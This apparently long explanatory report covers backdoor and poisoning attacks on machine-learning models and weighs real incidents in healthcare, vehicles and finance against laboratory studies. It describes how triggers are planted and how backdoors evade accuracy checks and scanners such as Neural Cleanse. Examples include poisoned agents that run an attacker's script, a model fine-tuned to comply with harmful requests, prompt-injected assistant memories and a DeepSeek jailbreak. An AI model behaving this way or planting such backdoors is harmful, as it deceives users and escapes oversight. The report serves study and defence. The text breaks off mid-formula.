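# Backdoor attacks on machine-learning systems in healthcare, autonomous vehicles and finance: plausible harms and documented precedents

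## What is a backdoor in a machine-learning model, and how could one get in?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in it and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its owner expects. Such tampering is possible because a model's behaviour is learned from examples rather than written line by line. An algorithm adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers (the weights) until the model's outputs fit the examples developers supply, and the finished weights are very hard for a person to interpret. Hospitals use such models to analyse scans and clinical notes, vehicle makers to recognise signs and pedestrians, and banks to score loans and flag fraud. Few of these organisations make every part of a model themselves, so they depend on a supply chain of outside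 datasets, pre-trained models, software and contractors.

### A stop sign with a sticker on it

The field's best-known example comes from *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) of New York University. They used a standard image-recognition network and 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs, which the network had to sort into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added copies of pictures to the training data with a small image pasted onto the sign, roughly the size of a Post-it note. The image was a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, depending on the run. They changed the label of every stop sign with this sticker to "speed limit". The network trained on this data learned to classify stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs, in addition to learning the correct rules.

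Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. It averaged 90.0% over the three kinds of sign for an honestly trained network and 89.3% for the network with the yellow-square backdoor. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger for which the model gives the output the attacker chose. With the yellow square, 90.3% of stop signs were classified as speed-limit signs. The rate was 94.2% with the bomb and 93.7% with the flower. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A single photograph with no moving car involved is weak evidence of how the attack would work on the road, but it shows that a digitally pasted trigger can carry over to a physical object.

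Such a model can pass a buyer's accuracy check, a problem that Gu and colleagues set out formally. The buyer has a private test set $D$ and accepts the delivered model $F$ only if its accuracy on $D$ is at least some target $a^*$. The attacker has a secret rule $P$, where $P(x)=1$ means that input $x$ contains the trigger, and wants $F$ to give a wrong answer whenever $P(x)=1$. The buyer collected $D$ from ordinary pictures of ordinary signs, none of which contains the trigger, so the check doesn't test for the attack. The attacker doesn't need to see the test set, and adding ten thousand more clean signs to it would only measure clean accuracy more precisely. Inspecting the network's structure wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, because the layers are the ones the buyer specified and only the weights differ.

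The bomb-trigger backdoor lowered accuracy on clean speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop partly hidden by the average accuracy of 87.1%. A buyer who could compare the model class by class with one that had no backdoor would have noticed the drop, but buyers don't usually have a second model for comparison.

### The ways in

*BadNets* considers an attacker who runs the whole training process, as a cloud provider or contractor might, and can change the data or the settings, or even set the weights by hand. Other ways of inserting a backdoor require less access.

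A malicious insider has the access closest to that of the attacker in *BadNets*. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in speech models and, in *You Are the Trigger*, list an insider as one possible culprit, alongside a compromised model provider and a poisoned later stage of training. The insider needs permission to change training code, labels or stored weights. Hospitals mostly buy their models, so this person is more likely to work for the vendor, but a hospital that fine-tunes a purchased model (trains it further on its own records) creates the same opportunity in its own informatics department. At a vehicle maker, the insider could be an engineer who trains the camera software or someone who manages labelling. At a bank that builds its fraud model in-house, whoever retrains the model has all the access needed.

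An attacker can tamper with a pre-trained model without access to the victim organisation. The attacker publishes a model, or replaces one that others already trust, and waits for someone to download it. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor would survive the retraining that usually follows. They took a US traffic-sign network in which a sticker caused random misclassification, and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% for a network retrained from a clean US one. On signs with the sticker it scored 61.6%, against 70.2% for the comparison network. Amplifying the neurons that responded to the sticker by a factor of 20 cut accuracy to 45.1% on stickered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. The backdoor therefore survived retraining, in that the sticker still lowered accuracy. The experiment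 did not test whether a backdoor that makes a network read stop signs as speed-limit signs would also survive.

For a hospital, the download is probably done out of its sight by an imaging company that builds on a public network. For a vehicle maker, a supplier of camera software does it, and at a bank, an analytics team might download an open language model to sort customer messages. *SoK* (2024), a review of security in medical AI, describes control over the model itself as generally out of reach for cybercriminals. That seems right for a model a vendor keeps on its own servers, but much less so for one that anybody may upload. Vassilev, in a presentation for the US standards agency NIST, lists open models as a way for backdoors to get in.

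A backdoor can get in through a corrupted update that replaces a model that has already passed its checks. The attacker needs control of the server that distributes the file or the credentials that mark it as genuine. In 2017 Gu and colleagues studied how people downloaded models from the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular library of 39 models. An attacker could have edited a link on its wiki, broken into a hosting server or altered a file in transit. Published checksums (short fingerprints of a file) should expose a swap, but the checksum for one widely used model did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments beneath it mentioned the mismatch. The researchers suspected that this was an innocent mistake. Another 22 entries had no checksum.

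That was a hobbyist-friendly library nine years ago, so it is weak evidence of how carefully a carmaker signs its software. But an attacker would need the same kind of access elsewhere. At a vehicle company, they would have to get into the system that builds and signs over-the-air updates, which is hard to breach but serves the whole fleet. In a hospital, they would get in through the vendor's maintenance connection. Banks retrain some models on a schedule, so new model files arrive routinely, and an attacker would need write access to wherever the approved version is stored.

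Data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from, can require the least access of any method, because a person who can add examples may be able to plant a backdoor without touching the model. *Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) judges that altering existing medical training data may be difficult or impossible, whereas adding new samples might be relatively easy. *SoK* considers backdoor poisoning feasible for cybercriminals who know little about the model. In a hospital, the attacker therefore needs to be able to enter records that will later be used for training, or to have a position at an institution that contributes to a shared dataset. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes an attack on clinical notes in which the attacker inserts short meaningless strings such as "mn" or "cf" into genuine notes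 and changes their labels.

Corrupting the labels is often harder for an attacker than planting the inputs. Anyone can put a sticker on a stop sign where a carmaker's cameras will film it, but an honest annotator will still label the picture as a stop sign. To repeat the *BadNets* result, the attacker would also need an accomplice at the labelling contractor. Clean-label attacks, which leave every label correct, avoid this problem but are harder to get right. Banks are probably more exposed, because customers create the records themselves by making payments, and whether a payment is labelled as fraud depends partly on whether anybody complains about it.

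### Two hundred and fifty documents

Language models are a special case because much of their training data comes from the public web. A hospital or bank that deploys one is exposed to any malicious text the developer's crawler collected, so an attacker needs no access to the hospital or bank. For a long time, the assumption was that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which for a large model is an implausible amount of writing.

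Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption in a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). In the main runs, each model trained on the standard amount of text for its size, about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of normal prose, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of text, and trained three models for each setup, 72 in total.

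The team measured the attack's effect by giving each model 300 held-out passages with and without the trigger and comparing the perplexity of its continuations, a measure of how improbable the text is. An increase of 50 is enough to mean visibly broken output. Training on 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, while the attack failed at every size with only 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

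The same pattern appeared when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning instead. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed, and fitted a formula to the results:

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $\beta$ the number of poisoned ones. Because $\beta$ sits in an exponent of an exponent, a small increase in $\beta$ offsets a large increase in $n$. If the training set grows from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples for the same success. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact figure is tentative.

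The headline figure of 250 documents makes the risk to a hospital or a bank look greater than it is, for several reasons. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is nearly harmless and easy to teach. Anthropic's summary of the work notes that earlier studies had found it harder to plant backdoors that write vulnerable code or bypass safety rules. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex data-stealing policy in a frontier model. The gibberish models also never went through post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. When the team put a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a related backdoor, one that switched its output from English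 to German, through simulated safety training, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both the harder behaviour and the later training in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The hidden behaviour was to download and run a script from the attacker's server. In the 4-billion-parameter agent, this behaviour survived the clean training. On 92.7% of prompts containing the trigger, the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries, and it never did so on ordinary command-line requests. The poisoned and clean base models had similar benchmark scores (58.5% and 58.3%), so, as in *BadNets*, the scores did not reveal the backdoor.

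But the attack used far more poisoned text, about half a million documents, or 0.1% of the training text. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with a different, weaker trigger, and the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, against 20% in the comparable run with the full amount. So 250 documents looks far too few to implant a damaging behaviour, at least in models of this size. Size may matter, because success rose steadily with model size in these experiments, and the team could not afford to train anything near production size. However, *PoisonForge* (2026), which poisoned the fine-tuning of models from 2 to 32 billion parameters, found all of them vulnerable and no consistent relationship with size.

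Anthropic points out that the attacker's real obstacle is getting text into the training set, since somebody who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. The number of documents needed may therefore matter less than access. Some evidence suggests that this obstacle is modest. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of some 400 million captioned images, would cost about $60. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, conclude that outsiders could poison training data through public discussion interfaces on other people's websites, and they built a method for estimating how much of this text survives developers' filters. Vasilios Mavroudis, a co-author of the 250-document study, told Nolan (2025),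 in *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI*, that companies should verify the sources of their data as manufacturers verify their suppliers.

### Who supplies the trigger

A planted backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears. Researchers more often classify triggers by form than by who supplies them. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026), for example, distinguishes explicit planted patterns from innocent-looking content, combinations of several triggers, and triggers that build up over time. For judging harm, it is more useful to know who supplies the trigger, because that determines whether the attacker must be present.

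In *BadNets*, the attacker supplies the trigger by putting a sticker on a sign. The attacker can choose the moment and the victim but has to reach the input each time, and a filter could detect the odd-looking object or string. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the attacker also had to supply the weaker trigger, a row of ten rare punctuation marks, by planting it in a web page or message the agent would process.

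Their stronger trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, which the victim would type during ordinary work. It worked equally well on paths that never appeared in the poisoned documents. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) uses phrases that people add unprompted, such as "please answer precisely". Krčo and colleagues made a person's voice the trigger. Using two minutes of genuine recordings of the actor Judi Dench, supplemented with cloned speech, they altered the speech-recognition model Whisper so that it replaced speech with a fixed phrase in 90.2% of unseen clips of her and 1.7% of clips of other speakers. The change also about doubled the rate of wrongly transcribed words on one benchmark of ordinary speech, from 6.7% to 13.2%. Further training on clean data removed the backdoor. Mavroudis raised a subtler possibility with Nolan, that a model could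 become a little less helpful when the wording of a request suggests that the user belongs to a certain group. This would be harder to notice than an outright refusal.

A trigger can also come from the environment. Krčo and colleagues review earlier audio backdoors triggered by footsteps, birdsong, background noise or the acoustics of a specific room. The attacker doesn't control when such a backdoor activates, but it can activate with nobody nearby. The distinction between environmental triggers and those an attacker supplies isn't sharp, because an attacker can play a recording of birdsong.

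Finally, the passage of time could trigger a backdoor. A language model has no clock, but the text it receives mentions dates and recent events. Souly and colleagues list discussion of events after the model's release as one type of trigger. Such a backdoor would stay inactive through every test that uses material from before the release, then start to activate in every copy at about the same time.

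### Neighbouring attacks

Four other attacks are easy to confuse with backdoors. They differ in what the attacker changes, and a defence against one may not stop another.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | When | On an ordinary test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | The model's weights, directly or through its training data | Before deployment, or in an update | Model passes |
| Adversarial example | Only the input | During use | Model passes, and nobody has tampered with it |
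| Prompt injection | Text that a language model processes | During use | Model passes, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Untriggered poisoning | Training data | During training | Accuracy often drops |
| Malware in a model file | Program code packed with the weights | Runs when somebody opens the file | Predictions may be perfectly normal |

Stickers on stop signs also appear in research on adversarial examples, which causes confusion between the two attacks. An adversarial attacker has to compute a pattern that happens to fool a network that nobody has tampered with, whereas a backdoor attacker can pick any sticker because the network has learned to respond to it. Gu and colleagues call adversarial examples bugs in non-malicious models and expect backdoors to remain possible even if those bugs are fixed. They also cite an earlier experiment on poisoning without a trigger, in which corrupting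 10% of the data made a network misclassify one category 99% of the time. A routine accuracy test would reveal a failure that large.

A backdoor's trigger can reach an agent inside a web page, just as an injected instruction can. The punctuation marks that Hu and colleagues used as a trigger contain no instruction, however, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands would find none. Malware in a model file is code that attacks the computer that opens the file. Ordinary security software has some chance of recognising that code, whereas a backdoor in the weights is only a set of numbers among billions of others.

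Some attacks, such as the chat-template attack, would need more than one label from the NIST (2025) taxonomy, a common reference for these terms. According to the OECD summary, the taxonomy covers evasion (fooling a model during use) and poisoning for predictive AI, and adds supply-chain attacks and prompt injection for generative AI. A chat template is a short script, shipped with a language model, that arranges the conversation before the model processes it. An attacker who edits the script can add a trigger and a hidden behaviour without changing the model's weights. By the strict definition, this is tampered software rather than a backdoor in the model, but a hospital or bank that installed the package would hardly notice the difference.

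## Has a backdoored model ever caused harm in these sectors?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a backdoored model harming a patient, a road user or a customer of a financial firm. Good records are scarce even for data poisoning in general, much of which involves no trigger. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) called well-documented real cases "few and far between" before presenting one of their own. Microsoft researchers recently planted a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons, but the company has not seen attackers use that technique, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*.

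Several real events do share something with a backdoor attack, and people sometimes cite them as proof that such attacks already happen. A ladder of evidence with four levels makes it easier to judge how close each event comes:

- Laboratory demonstration: researchers plant a backdoor in a model they control and show that it works.
- Tampering attempted in the wild: somebody alters a model that other people will use, or the data it will learn from, in order to hide a triggered behaviour in it. The attempt counts even if it fails.
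- Trigger activated in the wild: the trigger appears while the tampered model is in use, and the model does what the attacker chose.
- Harm confirmed: somebody loses health, life or money as a result, and investigators trace the loss to the hidden behaviour rather than to an ordinary mistake.

An event doesn't move up this ladder just because it did a lot of damage. The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 cost billions of dollars, but there is no public evidence that anyone altered a model's weights to commit it.

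The published experiments with stop signs, poisoned web text and cloned voices are all laboratory demonstrations, and such demonstrations have become cheap. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes one by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University. She fine-tuned a downloadable model on ten poisoned examples, after which it reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost under $100. The difficulty of making a backdoor therefore does not easily explain the lack of confirmed attacks. However, Paxton-Fear already had a copy of the model and did not have to persuade a hospital or a bank to install it.

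### Tampering with what a model learns

The closest claimed case to a triggered backdoor in a widely used product involves R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In early 2025 it emerged that R1 would drop its restrictions if a prompt told it to research what Pliny the Liberator says about "liberating" AI models and then to liberate itself. Pliny, a well-known pseudonymous writer of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), keeps a public repository of them covering more than 25 models. The prompt worked without an internet connection, and Figueroa and Pliny concluded that R1 had learned the jailbreaks from the repository during training, which they called data poisoning. They recalled that in July 2024 Dominick Romano, who hosts online discussions about AI, had predicted that poisoned text would take about six months to affect new models, because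 developers retrain only at intervals.

Figueroa and Pliny base their claim on the model's behaviour and show none of its training data. A model trained on large parts of the public web could have learned Pliny's ideas from many places besides the repository. The prompt is also a plain request to drop the rules, and a weakly guarded model might have complied regardless of whose name was in it. Running the same prompt with an invented name would have been a useful control, but they don't report one.

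Even if Figueroa and Pliny are right about the repository, it is doubtful that this was a backdoor, because a backdoor is deliberate. Publishing jailbreaks for people to use on current models is different from planting them for future models to learn. At most, R1 learned a phrase that unlocked hidden behaviour, without anyone having planned it, and somebody then used the phrase. Neither Figueroa nor Pliny identifies anyone who was harmed.

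Tampering during training is much better documented at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, although it involved no trigger. ByteDance dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024 and later sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the company alleged he had deliberately attacked the infrastructure it used to train AI models. It also demanded a public apology, according to Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. Rumours on the messaging service WeChat put the damage at more than 8,000 chips and tens of millions of dollars. ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs* reports that the company replied that Doubao, its main language model, was unaffected.

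Tian and his former colleagues still disagree about what he did. In an interview quoted in Yang's *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒* (2026), Tian denied poisoning anything. He said he had GPT write a program that stopped or froze another intern's jobs, and that he used it by hand about five times in ten days because that intern kept stopping other people's work. His former colleagues responded with a long technical document alleging sabotage from March until 30 July 2024. According to the summary in Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026), the first target was an image-generation project using fewer than 100 chips, and the main target later became a video model trained on hundreds of chips.

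The colleagues allege that the altered code imitated hardware trouble. Faults appeared at random, often on one machine out of a hundred, while monitoring readings stayed normal. A machine that had failed would then pass its tests once engineers isolated it. They suspected the storage system, the network switches and the software libraries, and worked in shifts around the clock for more than two months. Tian allegedly attended the meetings where they planned their next checks. On 30 July an engineer examining one repeatedly failing machine found that someone had modified a standard software library on it. According to login records, only Tian had used the machine, apart from the people responsible for it. The next day the team found a collection of sabotage scripts in his personal storage.

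Huxiu cautions that this is one side's account. The alleged duration has also grown, from two months in testimony that ChinaTalk quoted in 2024 to more than four in the new document, but three colleagues have put their names to the new document. iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports that a court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology. ByteDance has appealed.

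Even if every allegation is true, Tian did not plant a backdoor. The alleged changes ruined training runs and did not produce a finished model that would misbehave when triggered. The affair is a precedent by analogy for one part of a backdoor attack, because a fairly junior insider may have altered training code for months before anyone identified the cause. A competent backdoor would have been harder to notice, since it would not have caused the visible failures that the engineers were investigating the whole time.

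Open destruction is discovered much sooner than hidden tampering. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes what Chinese prosecutors call Beijing's first criminal case over damage to AI models. An engineer deleted 89 terabytes of a company's training material and models, and maintenance staff noticed after 17 hours. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison.

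### Tampering around a finished model

Sites where anyone can upload a model are an obvious place to distribute backdoored models, and criminals already use them to spread ordinary malware. In spring 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Somebody then uploaded an imitation to Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing site, with a nearly word-for-word copy of the description. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the instructions told users to run a script, which on Windows fetched a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The imitation topped the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers probably inflated that number to make the model look trustworthy. The security company HiddenLayer found six more uploads with a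 similar script.

This malware attacked the computer and didn't depend on how well the model redacted names, so it isn't a backdoor in a model. Nor is it evidence for or against anyone having planted one. The case does show that an attacker can get a malicious package in front of many users by borrowing a trusted name, which the distributor of a backdoored model would also have to do. Hospitals and banks hold a lot of the text that Privacy Filter is meant to clean, but The Hacker News doesn't name either among the victims.

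Some companies have tried to influence what an assistant recommends without changing its weights. In 2026 Microsoft reported on "Summarize with AI" buttons that companies had put on their web pages. Clicking one opened the reader's AI assistant with a prompt that asked for a summary of the page and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants keep notes about a user between conversations, so the instruction could influence an answer weeks later. Microsoft's researchers checked links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 such prompts from 31 companies. One promoted a health service as a source of expertise, and another promoted a financial blog as the best source of cryptocurrency advice. All the companies were real businesses, and the tools for making the buttons were free to anyone and promoted as a marketing aid.

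To the user, this closely resembles a backdoor, because somebody plants an instruction that the user doesn't know about and that has no effect until a relevant question comes up. But the instruction is stored in a list of saved memories that the user can open and edit, and it affects only that person's assistant, whereas a backdoor in the weights would affect everyone who uses the model. Microsoft classes the technique as prompt injection combined with memory poisoning.

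The 50 prompts are evidence of attempts, but not of harm. Microsoft doesn't say how many assistants stored the instructions, and it doesn't report any patient or investor acting on a slanted answer. Its story of a business owner who puts the firm's reserves into cryptocurrency on a poisoned assistant's advice is hypothetical. The prompts worked better on some assistants than on others, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours.

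The OECD, which runs a public monitor of AI incidents, nevertheless lists the case as one in which harm has occurred. In *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, it justifies this by saying that Microsoft tracked real attempts, which is a low bar for harm. The entry's AI-generated summary also refers to more than 50 companies, but that figure appears to be the number of prompts. Anyone who counts poisoning incidents from a database like this should check the original report for each one.

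In a confirmed theft, attackers took $6.34 billion from Binance, partly by using one of the company's internal AI tools. According to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026), the attack began in June, when an engineer looking for an AI coding tool installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs. The security team replaced the engineer's computer, but the attackers had learned who else worked on the company's wallets. In September they invited another employee to a fake job interview and had him download a coding exercise containing malware. On 20 October they used his computer and the AI tool to take over two more engineers' computers, one of which held a credential for deploying software on Binance's systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script that gave them access to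 the service that authorises transfers.

Binance's report identified neither the AI tool nor how the attackers used it, as HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* points out. Binance refers to "compromised internal AI tooling". ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* describes a flaw in the tool, which could mean an ordinary software bug, excessive permissions or a prompt injection. A backdoor in the underlying model would also fit the word "compromised", but nothing published so far points to one, and the attackers already controlled a computer inside the company. The FBI blames North Korea, which denies involvement. Binance froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), and promised to cover its users' losses.

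| Event | What the attacker altered | A backdoor in a model? | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and the jailbreak repository, 2025 | Possibly training text | Unproven, and probably not deliberate | At most a trigger activated in the wild |
| Fake Privacy Filter, 2026 | A script supplied with the model | No | None |
| ByteDance intern, 2024 | Training code and data, allegedly | No, since there was no trigger | None; analogy for insider access |
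| "Summarize with AI" buttons, 2026 | An assistant's saved memories | No, since the weights were unchanged | None; analogy for a dormant instruction |
| Binance theft, 2026 | Computers, credentials and an unnamed AI tool | No evidence of one | None; the harm came from a conventional intrusion |

### Research studies on lists of real cases

Published lists can make the record look fuller than it is. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), presents four "prominent real-world" cases of data poisoning as incidents that have already happened, but two of them are research projects.

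One real case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its users. A coordinated group fed it racist material. Within 16 hours it was repeating such things, and Microsoft shut it down. The attack used no secret trigger, and everyone could see what had gone wrong. The other case is the Pravda network, a group of more than 180 pro-Kremlin websites posing as news outlets. Investigators counted over 1,900 links to them across 44 language editions of Wikipedia, which AI developers use as training text. Hershkovitz writes that the operation successfully poisons training data, citing AI assistants that gave no warning when people asked about the network's content. An assistant that searched the web and trusted a bad source would behave the same way, so the missing warnings don't show what the models learned in training. The propaganda is also aimed at every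 reader and uses no trigger.

The third entry describes two ways to corrupt large public datasets, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich worked out in 2023. One is to edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot includes the false text before a volunteer can remove it. The researchers estimated that an attacker could reach at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents this way. The other is to buy expired web addresses that still appear in a dataset's index and put new content there. The study showed that both methods were practical, but it did not show that anyone had used them.

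The fourth entry, the only medical one, concerns warfarin, a blood thinner that doctors have to dose carefully because too much can cause fatal bleeding and too little can allow a clot to form. In 2018 Jagielski and colleagues used a research dataset of warfarin patients to calculate which false records would most distort a simple dose-prediction model. By Hershkovitz's account, the attack changed the predicted doses for 75% of patients by an average of 93.49%, and for 10% of patients by 358.89%. No patient took a wrong dose. The attack had no trigger, so it would be a laboratory demonstration of poisoning in general rather than of a backdoor.

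Hershkovitz is open about this in the entry, which twice uses the words "research demonstration". But the summary at the front lists the warfarin "case" alongside Tay and the Pravda network without that label, so someone who reads only the summary could easily believe that somebody had sabotaged a clinic's dosing software. Apart from the two research projects, the list contains no healthcare cases and no backdoors.

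### Rare, or unnoticed?

The empty record has two plausible explanations: backdoor attacks may be very rare, or they may happen and pass for ordinary model error. A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose that $N$ backdoors have harmed somebody, and that for each one there is an independent probability $d$ that somebody recognises it, proves it and makes it public. The probability of an empty record is then

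$$P(\text{no public case}) = (1-d)^N$$

If $d$, the chance that a harmful attack is recorded, is 0.5, five such attacks would all go unrecorded only about 3% of the time, so the lack of recorded cases would be good evidence that there have been very few. If $d$ is 0.01, even a hundred attacks would all go unrecorded 37% of the time. Nobody has measured $d$ for hospitals, vehicles or banks.

The chance that investigators would recognize a backdoor attack may be low. Models make many innocent mistakes, so one more gives little reason to suspect sabotage. The honestly trained network in *BadNets* misread about one traffic sign in ten. If the colleagues' account is right, skilled engineers at ByteDance spent months looking for ordinary causes of damage that someone had done deliberately. *Veneno digital* (Vega Barbas, Abtahi and colleagues, 2026) argues from a review of 41 studies that standard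 quality checks would miss poisoning in medical AI, though the attacks it describes are hypothetical.

Specialised scanners may not help much either. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, a laboratory attack on the large pre-trained image models that companies download and adapt. The trigger has no effect until the victim adapts the model by a particular lightweight method. In one test, it worked on 0.10% of images before adaptation, no more often than on a clean model, and on close to 99% afterwards. The researchers tried six published defences, and two of them, Neural Cleanse and ABS, rated all six poisoned models as clean. However, the researchers designed BadBone to evade such tools, and an attacker has to guess how the victim will use the model. When the researchers prepared the attack with data very unlike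 the victim's, one adapted model became nearly useless at its intended task, which the victim would have noticed.

The best argument that real backdoor attacks are rare is that no trail of visibly damaged models has come to light. Attackers vary in skill, so if many of them were planting backdoors, some would do it badly. Even some laboratory backdoors, such as the bomb sticker in *BadNets* and the voice trigger in Whisper, noticeably worsened ordinary performance. Widespread real attacks should therefore have produced many visibly damaged models, just as email fraud produces many clumsy messages. The argument would be stronger if more people were looking, since a company that finds a downloaded model disappointing will probably delete it and try another.

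A backdoor is also more likely to be discovered if it causes great harm. Binance published a dated account of its intrusion five days after the theft, because a loss of $6.3 billion brings in the FBI and every available specialist. A backdoor that caused a fatal crash or emptied a bank's accounts would attract similar attention. Investigators might still miss it, because they are used to tracing commands and logins, and a model's weights record neither. But they would surely be much more likely to find it than one that made a model occasionally approve a bad loan or overlook a small tumour. The lack of documented cases is therefore fairly good evidence that spectacular backdoor attacks are rare, but weak evidence about small, repeated ones. Covert tampering of this kind is plausible in finance, where US authorities have accused a researcher at the hedge fund Two Sigma of secretly altering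 its trading models.

The most direct way to separate the two explanations would be to measure $d$. A hospital or bank could plant a harmless backdoor in a test copy of one of its models, let the trigger produce some errors, and see whether the staff who investigate them find the cause. If they nearly always did, the lack of recorded cases would be much stronger evidence that no such harm has occurred.

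Auditors could also take a random sample of downloaded models in use and compare their weights with the developers' originals. If they checked 300 and found no unexplained changes, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such models had been altered after leaving the developer. This would catch a swapped file or a tampered update, but not a backdoor created by poisoned data in the developer's own training set.

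To tell a backdoor from an ordinary fault, investigators would have to look at the errors themselves. Ordinary mistakes tend to fall on difficult inputs, such as a blurred scan or a half-hidden sign. A backdoor should produce confident mistakes on easy inputs that share some irrelevant feature, and the mistakes should stop when that feature is removed. A model that learned a bad shortcut from its data by accident can fail in the same way, so the pattern alone wouldn't prove intent. Proof would more likely come from login records, altered files and scripts in somebody's personal folder, the sort of evidence that led ByteDance's engineers to Tian. A hospital, carmaker or bank can look for either kind of evidence only if it has kept the disputed input, the exact version of the model that processed it, and a record of who had access to that version.

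## Which real cases of hidden behaviour come closest?

No backdoor has been confirmed in these sectors, so the closest evidence comes from precedents by analogy, which are real events that share some features of a backdoor attack but did not involve a backdoored machine-learning model. Five such cases, from finance, healthcare and transport, involve accusations that a company or one of its employees hid behaviour in a product that other people relied on. Practice Fusion and Volkswagen have admitted it, and the other three cases are in dispute. Accidents such as Knight Capital's runaway trading software in 2012 and the mass stalling of robotaxis don't belong here, because nobody had hidden anything.

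### Trading models altered after approval

Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund, uses statistical models to forecast the prices of shares and other assets. Its researchers build the models from market data, and once the firm approves them, the forecasts influence what it buys and sells for clients. Jian Wu joined the firm in 2018 and became a senior vice president. US authorities allege that from November 2021 to August 2023 he secretly altered at least 14 models that he had created or helped to create.

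The alleged changes were to the models' parameters, which play much the same role as a neural network's weights. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, Wu made them after the firm had approved and released the models. Prosecutors also accuse him of secretly testing models on data that gave a false picture of how they would perform. The SEC, the US securities regulator, alleges in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) that Wu told the firm his models produced unique forecasts, when his changes had made them effectively copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models.

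Copying a good forecast sounds harmless, but a fund that combines many models depends on their making different mistakes. Suppose a fund averages ten forecasts, each with error variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors are independent. The average then has an error variance of $0.1\,\sigma^2$. If five of the ten become copies of a sixth, that sixth forecast effectively has a weight of 0.6 and the other four have 0.1 each, so the variance becomes

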